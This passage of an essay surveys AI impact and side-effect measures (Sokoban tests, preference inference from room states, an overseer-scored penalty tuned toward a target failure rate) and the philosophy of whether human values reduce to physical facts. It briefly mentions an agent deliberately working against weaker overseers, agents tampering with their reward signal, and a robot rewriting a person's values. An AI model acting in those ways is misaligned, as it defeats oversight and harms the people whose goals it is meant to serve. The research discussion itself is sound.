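Thinking about future tasks also helps when a job can't be undone, as in the box world, where the unreachability penalty failed. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but this prevents far fewer later tasks than burning down the kitchen would.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins, which disappear for good. The quickest routes push boxes against walls, where they get stuck. A penalty for irreversible actions stopped protecting the boxes as soon as the agent took a coin, and the agent trapped both boxes in one puzzle and all three in another. With the future-task reward, it trapped neither box in the two-box puzzle. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, but an agent using a neural network to approximate it trapped about one box on average.

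They set β to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task, without looking at the side effects. This makes the results more convincing than the earlier gridworld comparison, where the researchers picked the setting with the best hidden score. Designers could use the same rule for a real machine when they don't know what harm to look for. But the rule puts usefulness first. For the two caretaker robots, designers following it would set λ just under 1.67 so that one robot could rearrange the beads, but at that setting the other would still drop the key.

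### Preferences that are already visible

A machine may be able to learn something about human values without being taught. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives, and have left it roughly as they like it. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been walking around it.

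Their method imagines what a person, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived, and asks which preferences would make the present state likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, θ lists how much Alice cares about features such as the number of broken vases, and the sum runs over all the pasts that could have led to s₀. The robot looks for the θ that best explains s₀, then combines those preferences with the task it was given.

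Suppose a vase has a 95% chance of surviving a year in the room if Alice cares about it and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and that she is initially equally likely to care or not. When the robot finds the vase intact, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. A carpet would look much the same whether or not she liked it, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she does.

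Shah and colleagues compared this with relative reachability and with a penalty for any change in the features. In one world, a toy train runs around a track. The penalty for change made the robot break the train to stop it from moving, while the other two methods left the train alone.

In another version, the train needs batteries. There were two before Alice acted, and the robot finds one battery and a working train. It infers that she is willing to use batteries to keep the train running, so it delivers the second one, even when its only instruction is to go to a door. Under either penalty, using the battery counts as a side effect, so the robot doesn't use it and the train stops. Doing what Alice wanted required an irreversible change, and a penalty on change could not have given the robot a reason to make it.

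The method fails when people's behaviour doesn't reveal what they care about. In one room, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, so the robot learned nothing from her not having broken it, and walked over it on its own route. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and learned to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also give an example that this change wouldn't fix. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so a robot wouldn't infer from its presence that anybody wants it.

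Bob's beads are like the oxygen, because they are in a sealed jar and would have stayed in order whether he cared or not. Their order therefore gives the robot no evidence of his preference. The key is more like the vase in the busy room, because people have used it and keep putting it back on its hook. Random auxiliary goals gave the opposite result, with a heavy penalty for rearranging the beads and a light one for dropping the key. A designer could combine the two methods, since each protects something the other misses.

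Using both would also guard against mistakes, because a robot that infers the wrong preferences from a room needs something else to limit what it does. For the robot to make these inferences in the experiments, the researchers had to choose the features by hand, give it complete knowledge of how its world worked, and use worlds small enough to consider every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of this with learned models that work backwards from what the robot sees. Their program could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state. This is progress towards more realistic worlds, but it doesn't test whether the program avoids side effects.

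### When nobody can calculate what is attainable

All these methods have to estimate what an agent could achieve under other goals, or what a person might have done in the past. This is difficult for an agent built on a language model that edits software, because nobody can list the states it might reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati (2026), keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers:

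Δ(s, a) = Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Each qᵢ is one overseer's score for an action, and a₀ is a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check, or anything else that produces a number. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is how much the agent favours the action. This defines an action's impact as how differently the overseers rate it from the default, so an action they all rate as much safer than the default gets a penalty too.

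The method also adjusts λ as the agent works. After each action, it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets

λ(new) = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of bad outcomes that people are willing to accept and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, λ rises by 0.95 after a bad outcome and falls by 0.05 after a harmless one. It therefore stays level overall if there is one bad outcome for every 19 harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes won't exceed the target, even in the worst sequence of situations, as long as the agent becomes safe once λ is high enough.

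They report that in a modified test of software repair, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. In a set of games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving most of the reward. The rate of violations was close to the target in both the software test and the games.

This lets designers set the strength of a penalty without guessing. But the adjustment depends on someone recognizing a bad outcome, so the designers still have to say what they consider bad. They also have to be able to survive that outcome, because λ can't rise in time to prevent a catastrophe on the first failure. Accepting a 5% failure rate may be reasonable if the failures are bugs that people can find and fix.

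## Do values reduce to more basic terms?

Even a penalty that adjusts itself depends on what somebody considers bad. But if people's values are facts about their brains, a measure that uses those values might still be a measure of the physical world. Turner seems to rule this out. Writing as TurnTrout, he says that attainable utility explains why objects matter to us but doesn't reduce back to objects: "The buck stops here, and seems to always stop here."

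This claim runs together four questions:

- Do chains of reasons end? Anna may want the key for the sake of the workshop, and the workshop for the sake of making chairs.
- Does having a value consist in psychological or physical facts about the person who has it?
- Can we define "valuable" without using other evaluative words?
- If values do reduce to something else, would the full account be short enough to write down?

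Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, makes similar distinctions between semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative kinds of moral realism.

A person's reasons for valuing something can end at one thing, while the fact that he values it depends on another. Suppose Bob cares about the order of the beads in the jar for its own sake. His chain of reasons ends at a physical object, the jar. But what makes it true that he values the order is something about Bob, and perhaps about his brain.

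Bob also shows that Turner ends the chain in an odd place. If Anna keeps the key all her life and never opens the workshop, her attainable utility is 10 throughout, but she hasn't got what she wanted. Some people enjoy having options for their own sake. But for most of us, being able to get what we want matters because of what we would get, so the chain ends with those things.

### What a calculator's answer depends on

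Turner's comparison with a calculator is more helpful for understanding what it is to have a value. If you type 7 + 5, electric currents make the screen show 12. Philosophers say that the answer *supervenes* on the calculator's physical state, which means that the answer can't differ unless that state does too. But the sum is still about numbers. An abacus gives the same answer with beads on wires, and a child gives it with neurons. Different physical things can realise the same calculation, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*.

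Anna's preference could work the same way. Her brain may determine what she wants, but what she wants, to use the workshop, has nothing to do with her brain. A robot made of quite different parts could want the same thing.

Very different physical events can also matter to someone in the same way. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites the psychologists Roseman and Smith, who note that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both make someone sad if they see each event as the loss of something they valued. Sotala finds a simple version of this in a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. When it played Space Invaders, its internal representation placed some screens close together because they were about equally promising, even though they looked different, and kept apart screens that looked alike but differed in value. Comparing the screens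 by the number of changed pixels would have grouped them differently.

Supervenience alone implies only that someone who knew all the physical facts, and the right rule for interpreting them, could work out what Anna values, but it doesn't specify the rule.

### Are values what past rewards leave behind?

Sotala looks for the rule in reinforcement learning. A program that learns from rewards gives a high value to any state from which it can reliably reach a reward. Suppose finishing a chair gives Anna a reward of 10, and each step further away multiplies the value by 0.9. Standing at the workbench is then worth 9, and standing outside with the key is worth 8.1. She would benefit from a single concept, "able to get into the workshop", that covers having the key in her hand, in her coat or on its hook.

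Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have previously received rewards. On his account, these concepts carry good or bad feelings, and we come to care about them for their own sake. In his comments on the essay, he gives the example of a child whose parents praise them for sharing toys. Eventually the child wants to share even without the praise. Other values remain instrumental and lose their appeal once they stop leading to rewards.

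A simulation in *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) provides some evidence that a mechanism like this can work. Caregivers reward the simulated learners for certain behaviour, and this feedback also trains an internal model that keeps producing rewards when no caregiver is there. The internal rewards kept the learners from unlearning what they had been taught. The simulation shows how values could persist after the rewards that produced them stop, but not that children's brains work this way.

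But past reward can't fully explain what we value. Sotala describes an experiment with rats that normally dislike intensely salty tastes. When the rats were short of salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition, so they had no memory of it being rewarding. Sotala takes this as evidence that the brain recalculates values to suit the state of the body. That seems right, so we couldn't work out what someone values now from their past rewards alone. We would also need to know how their brain recalculates values.

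He also acknowledges that the account isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. Another gap is that he focuses on what people like, although the brain has partly separate processes for liking and wanting. He chose liking because it seemed closer to what truly matters to us, but that choice depends on a judgement about value.

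Turner raised a different difficulty in the discussion under his essay. Sotala had suggested that someone whose picture of the world collapses can build a new one by working out which picture best serves their values. Turner asked how they could do this when their values seem undefined during the crisis. Sotala answered that the real core values probably survive. He suspects they are feelings, such as feeling loved rather than despised, safe rather than threatened, or competent rather than useless. On this view, people pursue these feelings and not any state of the outside world. An athlete who has to give up sport because of a disability may lose what seemed a fundamental part of their identity but still find other ways to feel competent.

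This explains the athlete well, but it explains what people want less convincingly. Suppose Anna's friends secretly despise her but pretend so well that she always feels loved. If she values only the feeling, she has lost nothing, and a machine that protected her values would help her friends keep up the act, like the machine that distracts the driver from the cliff. Sotala's own paper suggests a better reading. Evolution favoured animals that had many descendants, but the animals couldn't observe this, so they evolved to pursue food and safety. In the same way, good feelings may teach us to value our friends without being the thing we value. The feelings would then explain how Anna came to care whether her friends really love her.

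### What would someone value if they knew more?

Philosophers have tried to reduce values to what people *would* want, so that what they actually want can be mistaken. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposes roughly that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Lewis's definition leaves several things to specify, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

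The last of these runs into a problem in the caretaker's building, because Anna and Bob could both know everything about the key and the beads and still want different things. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence. If a value has to be something that everyone would value under ideal conditions, then neither the key nor the order of the beads qualifies, and the robot can destroy both without affecting anything of value. If instead the key is a value for Anna and the order of the beads is a value for Bob, the theory fits Turner's definition of impact, which also gives a separate answer for each person.

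The 2016 post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* describes Railton's example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller choosing between milk and water. Water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants. He can learn this from experience, and after enough trips he may come to want clear drinks for their own sake.

Suppose the caretaker robot pours away Lonnie's last bottle of water while he is dehydrated but longing for milk. The robot has done nothing to him by the standard of his present desires, but it has done him real harm if we go by what he would want once he understood his condition. The second answer seems better, and it still depends only on facts about Lonnie's body and how he would react to information. But someone has to decide how much information to imagine giving him. Telling him that he is dehydrated is very different from giving him so much knowledge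 that he becomes another person with other interests.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, applies a similar approach to morality. He argues that moral properties are objective though relational, supervene on natural properties, and may be reducible to them. He accepts that such a property need not move everyone who recognises it. His example is a knave who knows that justice serves the general welfare, and so agrees that his own conduct is unjust, but who doesn't value justice. Railton therefore distinguishes what someone values from what meets a standard they recognise as genuine.

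### Can we define "valuable"?

At the start of the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that all such definitions fail. According to *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014), he thought it was a fallacy to try to define moral terms that are simple and unanalysable, and his clearest example was the hedonist who says that goodness is simply pleasantness.

Moore's best-known argument is the *open question argument*. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood the words would know that a pleasant thing is good, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But we can sensibly wonder whether some pleasure is good, so the words don't mean the same thing. The argument seems to work against Lewis's definition too, since we can understand the claim that people would value something under ideal conditions and still wonder whether it is valuable.

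The usual reply is that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by Yudkowsky, imagines a species that values warmth in the outside world. When scientists suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles, one member of the species pictures many moving objects, gets no sense of lovely warmth from the picture, and rejects the idea. But heat is disordered motion, even though the question "These particles are moving quickly, but is that heat?" was open for centuries.

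Yudkowsky uses the example to discuss what we should value, not to answer Moore, but it shows why an open question about two words can't rule out that they refer to the same thing. It doesn't show that goodness is identical to anything natural. Scientists could settle the question about heat because everyone agreed on what heat does. For instance, it melts ice and flows from hot objects to cold ones, and moving particles explain both. People agree much less about what an account of goodness would have to explain.

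A related problem remains even if we find the right identity. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a case in which we ought to do something, but ought not to do it by a rival standard, "ought-twin". Knowing both facts, we still have to decide which standard to follow, and Railton's knave faces much the same choice. The commentary argues that several replies fail, including the reply that our own standard is more natural than its twin.

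The value-based view of impact can mostly avoid this dispute. To say that Anna loses 8 points, we need to know what she wants, but not whether it is good. Moore's question does arise when a designer decides whose losses the robot should avoid, because someone could know exactly how much the robot's actions matter to Anna and still ask whether to care.

### Would the reduction be short?

Arbital's page on low impact calls the question of which variables matter "complicated, fragile, high in algorithmic complexity". The *algorithmic complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The page adds that the boundaries of our concepts have "Humean degrees of freedom", after the philosopher David Hume. Two people can agree on all the facts and still draw the boundary of what matters differently, so a machine can't find the right boundary just by learning more about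 the world.

Even if values reduce completely to physics, some may have no short description. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a house, so that it has about a billion possible states. If Anna cares only whether she can reach her tools, a one-line program can compute how much she likes each state. If her liking depends on all 30 facts without any pattern, the program has to contain something like a table with a billion entries. Both preferences could be physical facts about her brain.

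Which kind of preference people have is partly an empirical question. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky complains about people who think they have found one great moral principle from which all other values follow, and that it's all anyone needs to program into a superintelligence. *Value theory* (2014), an essay on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's website, says that philosophers in the late twentieth century tended to prefer theories with only a few goods, but that there is no persuasive reason for this. It says a theory should unify values where it can, but not by ignoring values that seem compelling, and that there is an immense variety of plausible values.

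Sotala's list of core feelings, "loved, safe and competent", is short only because it leaves out how the brain recognises that someone is loved, so it isn't a real counterexample. He guesses that an infant starts with a simple detector for smiles, which grows into an increasingly sophisticated model of what being loved means. To recognise love, a program would need that model, including everything the person had learned from parents, friends and partners.

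We also can't count on finding a short description of people's values by watching what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record of behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations don't settle what an imperfectly rational agent wants. Anna may walk to the workshop every morning because she likes it there and is good at getting what she likes, or because she hates it and is bad at avoiding what she hates. We find the second explanation absurd because we already know something about people.

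People also haven't stated an attitude to most things that could happen. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who successfully communicates his views on tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise. A machine would still have to guess what he would think of technologies and disasters that nobody has seen yet.

### When the picture of the world changes

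Sotala's example of such a case is the aeroplane. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Once people could fly, it mattered whether landowners could keep planes out. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, because otherwise every flight across the continent would expose the operator to countless lawsuits. If a plane crossed 1,000 properties and each owner had a 99.9% chance of saying yes, the chance of getting everyone's permission would be only about 37%.

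Sotala thinks the old idea of ownership was effectively two-dimensional, and that people extended it by asking what it was for. A plane at a sufficient height does landowners no harm, while banning flights over private land would have made air travel nearly impossible. Someone who had only a list of preferences, with "ownership extends upwards" on it, couldn't have reasoned like this. He admits that he doesn't know how people reached the decision. Even so, the case supports his claim that we need to understand the reasons behind a preference before applying it to something new.

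The landowners knew what land was, but the problem is worse when the things someone cares about don't appear in their new picture of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so it can no longer tell which outcomes satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out what to care about.

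An agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to what it senses, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers want the agent to change its surroundings, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal. He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state x in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state y in the old one. The new utility of x is then

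U′(x) = Σ φ(y | x) U(y)

where U is the old utility function and the sum runs over the old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that makes the two models agree as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

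He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best of ten attempted translations matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of its four squares, the fourth of the five would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

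De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A deeper limitation is that it matches states only by how they behave. Suppose the old model has one state where a friend is happy and another where the friend is unhappy but pretends so well that the agent could never tell the difference. Swapping the two states changes none of the model's predictions, so the method can't determine which of them a new state corresponds to. An agent that assigns 1 to the happy state and 0 to the other could end up with its goal reversed. Jollybard comments under TurnTrout's essay that we translate old concepts into a new ontology, but that doesn't help here, because there may be several translations, and they can differ on the very thing the agent cares about.

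Yudkowsky's page on rescuing the utility function treats the choice of translation as a question of value. He advises that when something you care about turns out to be made of something else, you should by default feel about the parts as you felt about the whole. The species that values warmth should go on valuing it, because warm water really does contain heat, even though the heat is moving particles. Giving up all feelings about warmth would be just as consistent, but he argues that keeping them seems the more sensible way to resolve the confusion to someone who hasn't yet decided.

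The default doesn't always give a single answer. If the species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, it would have to decide whether to keep both. Or suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that this fluid made warmth good. They could look for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing for them to go back to their earlier liking for warmth, before the theory. He says the same about someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

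But Yudkowsky doesn't want to discard every moral theory in this way. For example, Alice believes in private property and then realises that property is made of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. Her belief didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so she can reasonably keep it and not worry about the air. Yudkowsky lists several rules for deciding which theories to keep but doesn't choose among them, and physics alone can't settle that choice.

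### What do values refer to?

Wentworth's objection about the believer in ghosts is an extreme case of a difficulty that also affects ordinary values. In *The Pointers Problem*, he points out that people mostly care about *latent variables*, things in their model of the world that they have to infer from what they see and hear. Examples include other people's happiness, trees, and cars. We want the real things to go well, not just our estimates of them, but we can describe what we want only in terms of our own model.

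Wentworth imagines a machine that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only when the pictures show mass graves. The machine may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. To correct it, we have to specify that the person cares about the killings themselves, and the machine then needs a way to identify which features of its model count as killings.

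This choice is hard when the machine's model is much better than the person's. Using the person's model will lead the machine to make bad predictions, but its own model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth thinks some cases are manageable. Even an alien with a completely different worldview could notice that examining one tree tells you a lot about others, and so discover the pattern we call "tree". The workshop key is another easy case. The caretaker robot might describe the key by the position of every notch, while Anna thinks of it only as the thing that opens the door. If a notch wears down by a tenth of a millimetre, the robot can find out whether it is still Anna's key by trying the lock.

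A complete account of Anna's brain might show that she wants her sister to be happy, and how strongly, without showing which facts about her sister would satisfy her. To learn that, we would have to know what Anna would say about borderline cases, such as a sister who is content only because she takes a drug, and Anna may not have decided. Reducing wanting to physical facts about the person is therefore only part of the task, because we also need to know what the want refers to.

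### Does a reduction bring back the world-state view?

Suppose someone completes both parts, so they can read from Anna's brain what she wants and say which physical situations would count as her getting it. The impact of dropping the key would then be a physical relation between Anna and the rest of the world. A complete description of the world includes Anna's brain, so a computer with that description could calculate her loss of 8 points without added information about values.

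The fact that Anna's preferences can be calculated from a complete physical description does little to support the world-state view. The same is true of any fact that supervenes on physics, including which sums a calculator gets right and which jokes Anna finds funny. A measure that has to find Anna in the description, work out her preferences and use them to weight everything else loses the main attraction of the world-state view, which was that it didn't depend on anyone's preferences.

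Whether a substance is poisonous is a physical matter, not a matter of opinion, but it depends on which animal eats it. An amount of chocolate that a person can safely eat can poison a dog, so we can't measure chocolate's toxicity by analysing the chocolate alone. Similarly, if Bob were the only person in the building, the key would fall down the same drain, but the impact would be zero. This is the sense in which Railton says a property can be both objective and relational.

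A reduction would therefore help the value-based view most. A physicalist, who thinks that the physical facts fix all the others, might worry that a measure based on values brings in something science can't study. If values are facts about brains and what they represent, that worry goes away. It would still be hard in practice to find out what people want, and the ethical question of whose wants to count would remain.

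Reducing values to more basic terms wouldn't settle whether to use the values someone had before a change or the ones they have afterwards, which was the question raised by the pill that makes murder seem fine. Suppose the robot drops the key and then alters Anna's brain so that sitting in the corridor is worth 10 to her. By her old utility function, she has lost 8 points. If we use the utility function she has at each moment, she could attain 10 before and can attain 10 now, so the impact is zero. Sotala suggests asking whether a person would approve, by their existing values, of the machine rewriting their brain, and forbidding it if they wouldn't. That protects Anna from the robot. But he also wants machines to let people's values develop, and warns against one that learns a set of values and enforces them after the people have changed their minds. A scan of Anna's brain could show how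 her preferences had changed, but not which ones we should use to measure the impact.
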